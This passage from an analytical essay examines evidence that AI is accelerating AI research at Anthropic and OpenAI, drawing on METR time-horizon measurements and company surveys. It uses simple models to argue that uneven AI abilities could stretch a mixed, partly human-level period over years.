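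To build the index, Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude rated how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

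Staff estimates are no more reliable as a measure of speed. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, concluded in May that an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also doubted that researchers' productivity gains were large enough to greatly accelerate progress.

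By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. The company's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

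The strongest evidence comes from an investigation METR published in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The blogger thezvi quotes these conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

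| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic's own figure |
| Research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's index, rated by Claude |
| Staff output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times as much | Staff estimates |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | About 12 times as high | Staff estimates, reported by METR |
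| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data |
| Overall pace of improvement, October 2026 | About twice the earlier pace | METR's judgement |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the increase in pace. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

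Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The acceleration is clear only with the scores of unreleased models. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before.

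The estimated acceleration also depends on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 estimate may be more relevant to how long AI stays near the human level, because that depends on the best AI from any company.

A twelvefold rise in productivity and a doubling of overall progress may seem inconsistent, but Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, can reconcile them. If a share p of a process becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

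1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With s = 12, p has to be only about 55% for the whole process to go twice as fast. The other 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish or for a colleague to check the code. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the whole process would be only 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. METR didn't see evidence of any bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

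We can't infer r directly from the doubled pace either. Benchmark indexes often behave more like logarithms of ability, so each extra point represents a similar percentage gain. On such a scale, r = 1 produces a steady rise, and a lasting acceleration from AI's own work means r is above 1. If the index's growth rate doubled, r would be 2 if C had also doubled, but about 1.33 if C had increased eightfold. But there is no agreed measure of C, and a year is too short to show that the acceleration will last.

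According to thezvi, Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's index and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude has already taken over. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. The company thinks AI may learn this kind of judgement the way it learned to explain jokes, but accepts that today's training methods might not be enough.

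## How uneven abilities lengthen the passage

If AI learns to write code several years before it learns to choose research problems, it will spend those years ahead of people at coding and behind them at choosing problems. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the longer this mixed period lasts. The balance claim can therefore weaken the duration claim, because the design differences that make a human ability profile unlikely can also leave some abilities years behind others.

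### Ten abilities, one after another

Suppose that human work draws on ten abilities, and that AI takes two years to cross the human range in each. It enters the range for the first ability in year 0, the second in year 2, and so on until the tenth in year 18. Only one ability is in the human range at any moment, so the AI never has a human profile of abilities. Yet it takes 20 years to go from below human in everything to above human in everything.

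If S is the time between the first entry and the last, and c is the time AI needs to cross the range in one field, the whole passage takes

T = S + c

which is 18 + 2 in this example. The table keeps c at two years and moves the entries closer together.

| Years between entries | Spread (S) | Whole passage (T) | Most abilities in the human range at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 years | 20 years | 1 |
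| 1 | 9 years | 11 years | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 years | 6.5 years | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 years | 3.8 years | 10 |
| 0 | 0 years | 2 years | 10 |

Faster crossings alone would barely shorten the passage. If AI crossed each range in two months but entered them on the original dates, the passage would still take more than 18 years. A short crossing time in a single field, such as competitive programming, is therefore weak evidence of how long the whole passage will take.

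If each of the ten abilities takes two years to cross the human range, AI can get them all past it in under four years only if all ten are in the range at once, at least briefly. During that overlap, AI would have a roughly human profile. It can pass through quickly without such a profile only if each crossing is very short and the next starts soon after. For example, ten one-month crossings in a row would take ten months.

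A single advance that raised every ability could bring the dates when they reach human level closer together. AI that sped up its own development could do the same, but only for abilities that had not yet reached that level. If the passage would otherwise take 20 years and progress became ten times as fast after year 10, the last ten years would shrink to one, and the passage would still take 11 years.

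Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* avoids this complication by putting AI on a single scale of intelligence. In one version of his "moderate takeoff", AI matches the village idiot in 2050, an average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. On a single scale, all abilities reach each level together, so S is zero by assumption and the passage takes only as long as one crossing.

The time that the AI with ten abilities spends at a human level overall depends on how we average its abilities. If each ability improves at the same steady pace before, during and after its crossing, the plain average is in the human range only from year 9 to year 11, when the lead in the early abilities makes up for the weakness of the late ones. But if we give no credit for going beyond the best human, the average enters the range in year 12 and reaches the top in year 20, so it stays there for eight years instead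 of two. Which average to use depends on whether a surplus of one ability can replace another.

### When a job needs every step

In many jobs, an AI's strength at some steps can't make up for its weakness at another. Suppose a job requires ten steps, and an AI working alone succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 20% of the time at the tenth. If the steps are independent, it finishes the job about 18% of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.2). Making the nine strong steps perfect raises this only to 20%, while raising the weak step to 99% brings it to 90%.

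Such an AI might seem unimpressive for years and then suddenly become able to do the whole job. Someone who counted only completed jobs could miss most of the mixed period and see a quick passage at its end.

AI research has steps of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on the company's own use of AI, reports that its coding agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more of OpenAI's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models.

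If a project needed one task of each of these five kinds, and success at each were independent of the others, agents alone would complete about 1.4% of projects. If people did the three kinds of task that agents do worst, agents would complete the other two without a failure in 57% of projects. Real projects are not this simple, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the agents improved.

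People can do the steps that the AI can't. Suppose each step of the ten-step job takes a person an hour. If an AI does nine of them in a minute each and a person does the tenth, the job takes 1 hour 9 minutes instead of ten hours, which is 8.7 times as fast. If the person first has to spend three hours checking the AI's work, the job is only 2.4 times as fast.

OpenAI's researchers already work this way. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Uneven AI can evidently be very valuable, though a survey is weaker evidence than an actual trade.

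A company can also reorganise a job to remove a step that its AI does poorly. If the AI reads handwriting badly, the company can ask customers to type their details into a web form.

Human help makes uneven AI useful sooner but doesn't shorten the passage, because the AI still lacks the ability that the person supplies. Reorganising work can shorten the passage by removing the need for an ability. Dropping the last of the ten abilities would cut it from 20 years to 18, and dropping the last five would cut it to ten.

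### Time horizons since GPT-4

General-purpose models have had uneven abilities since at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. An editor's note in *Superintelligence FAQ* says that GPT-4 scored better than 89% of humans on the SAT, LSAT and bar exams. But GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

The best AI at a given moment may also be more than one system. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index for mathematics with 170 points but scored 164 for software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A company that used both models could cover some of each one's weaknesses.

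The best-known measure of progress since GPT-4 is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

To find a model's horizon, METR pays experts to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to the model, with six attempts at each, and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

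P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% horizon. b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a b of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 26% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

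An AI model's results can vary widely even among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single time horizon therefore doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are within software work.

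Horizons have grown very fast. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate figures:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figure for GPT-5 is higher than the original one because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be between 3.5 and 5.6 months. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview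 in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A time horizon doesn't show when AI matches people. A person can stay with a project for years, so no particular task length marks the top of the human range. And a model with a 50% success rate is as good as the experts only if they also fail half the time.

METR itself lists more limits. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The experts who do them know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is better understood as two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

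In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's time horizons about whether AI will replace office workers. He points out that METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to convert a horizon into a share of jobs. They matter less for comparisons between models, because every model is measured against the same tasks and human times.

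The horizons also give a rough idea of how far apart AI's abilities are in time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the group extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in the strongest field is D times as long as in the weakest, and both double every d months, the weakest field reaches any given length d × log₂D months after the strongest:

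| Strongest horizon divided by weakest (D) | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 10,000 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

If human-level performance corresponded to about the same task length in every field, this lag would equal the spread, S. On these figures, a mixed period would last years but not decades, even though each field was improving exponentially. It would last longer if the weakest fields also improved more slowly.

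METR's latest results suggest that some abilities might lag behind others. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of them. METR had added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because a program can't check this kind of work, which makes reinforcement learning harder to use.

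### Whether current models are human-level

Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes the best case that general-purpose models have been roughly human-level for years. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he argues that AI became general as soon as developers trained large language models on unlabelled text and people began to use them interactively. Such a model can attempt any task that someone can describe, and it may perform below, at or above the human level. He sees everything since then as a change of degree, so he considers any later threshold for AGI arbitrary.

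He also has a modest view of what individual people can do. A random city-dweller probably can't prove theorems, hunt game or explain how a flush toilet works, and in one study most people couldn't draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. Humanity's great achievements are collective, and language models learn from the collective record. Compared with one ordinary person, then, GPT-4 may already have been roughly human-level on average. But a system could attempt every task and do most of them badly, so his argument needs scores from a wide range of tasks, not just evidence of generality.

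Recent tests on real work support the view that AI is still below the human level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own research, including the two that lead its capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, because a research institute's employees are specialists, and most adults would not meet it either.

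Naam makes a similar case using time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview is 80% reliable on tasks of about four hours. But data from inside AI companies, which Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible tasks, suggest that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for recent models based on the METR trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

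Part of this gap comes from which humans are used for comparison. Naam notes that an expert in the exact field can be up to ten times as fast as the people whose work METR times, so a task that takes 16 minutes at OpenAI might take one of METR's people more than two and a half hours. That could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. He also accepts that exponential growth can close a large gap quickly, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings.

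His stronger point is that reliability in real work is rising slowly. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this:

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

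The last two rows come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. These are rough estimates, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. They suggest that AI can make rapid progress on long tasks while remaining unreliable on much shorter ones.

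OpenAI's staff also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher was not at all sure that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas.

Yudkowsky himself now accepts that whether ChatGPT is generally intelligent depends on what the question means. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), he and Nate Soares write that ChatGPT feels "generally dumber in some deep sense" than a human, and that GPT-5 is probably less general at reasoning than a child. They compare the question with chess, in which nobody could name the exact day when programs reached the human level, though that day had clearly passed by the time programs could crush the world champion. In mid-2025, they placed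 AI about halfway between being clearly less intelligent than people and being more or less intelligent depending on the task.

By November 2026, this dependence on the task was clear. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 has become much better at controlling robots, and that it beat most specialised systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Physical skill may therefore be catching up, though a comparison with other AI doesn't show how close it is to a person's.

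These disagreements are mostly about standards. Agüera y Arcas compares AI with an individual who has ordinary gaps in knowledge, while Hong compares it with a professional who can do a whole job. Someone could accept both accounts and conclude that AI is above the human level at some tasks and below it at others. By November 2026, general-purpose AI had been in this mixed condition for at least three years and eight months.

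### What a long mixed period would mean for the 2002 claim

A mixed period of several years would not refute the balance claim. AI's strengths and weaknesses could differ from a human's throughout that period, as they do in the example of ten abilities, and the longer this difference lasted, the more it would support the claim.

The same period would refute the duration claim if "roughly human overall" covers any AI that isn't clearly below or above people. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of near-human AI is about this broad. Years of such AI would mean no hard takeoff had happened at that stage. They would also contradict the more general idea that AI doesn't stay in the human range for long, unless about four years doesn't count as long.

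The duration claim could still hold under a stricter definition. If AI has to match people in every ability, today's models have not yet reached the human level, so their time in a mixed condition doesn't count as time at that level. They would be infrahuman AI, which Yudkowsky expected could last. In the example of ten abilities, the weakest is in the human range only from year 18 to year 20, so by this definition AI passes through the human level in the last two years of a 20-year mixed period.
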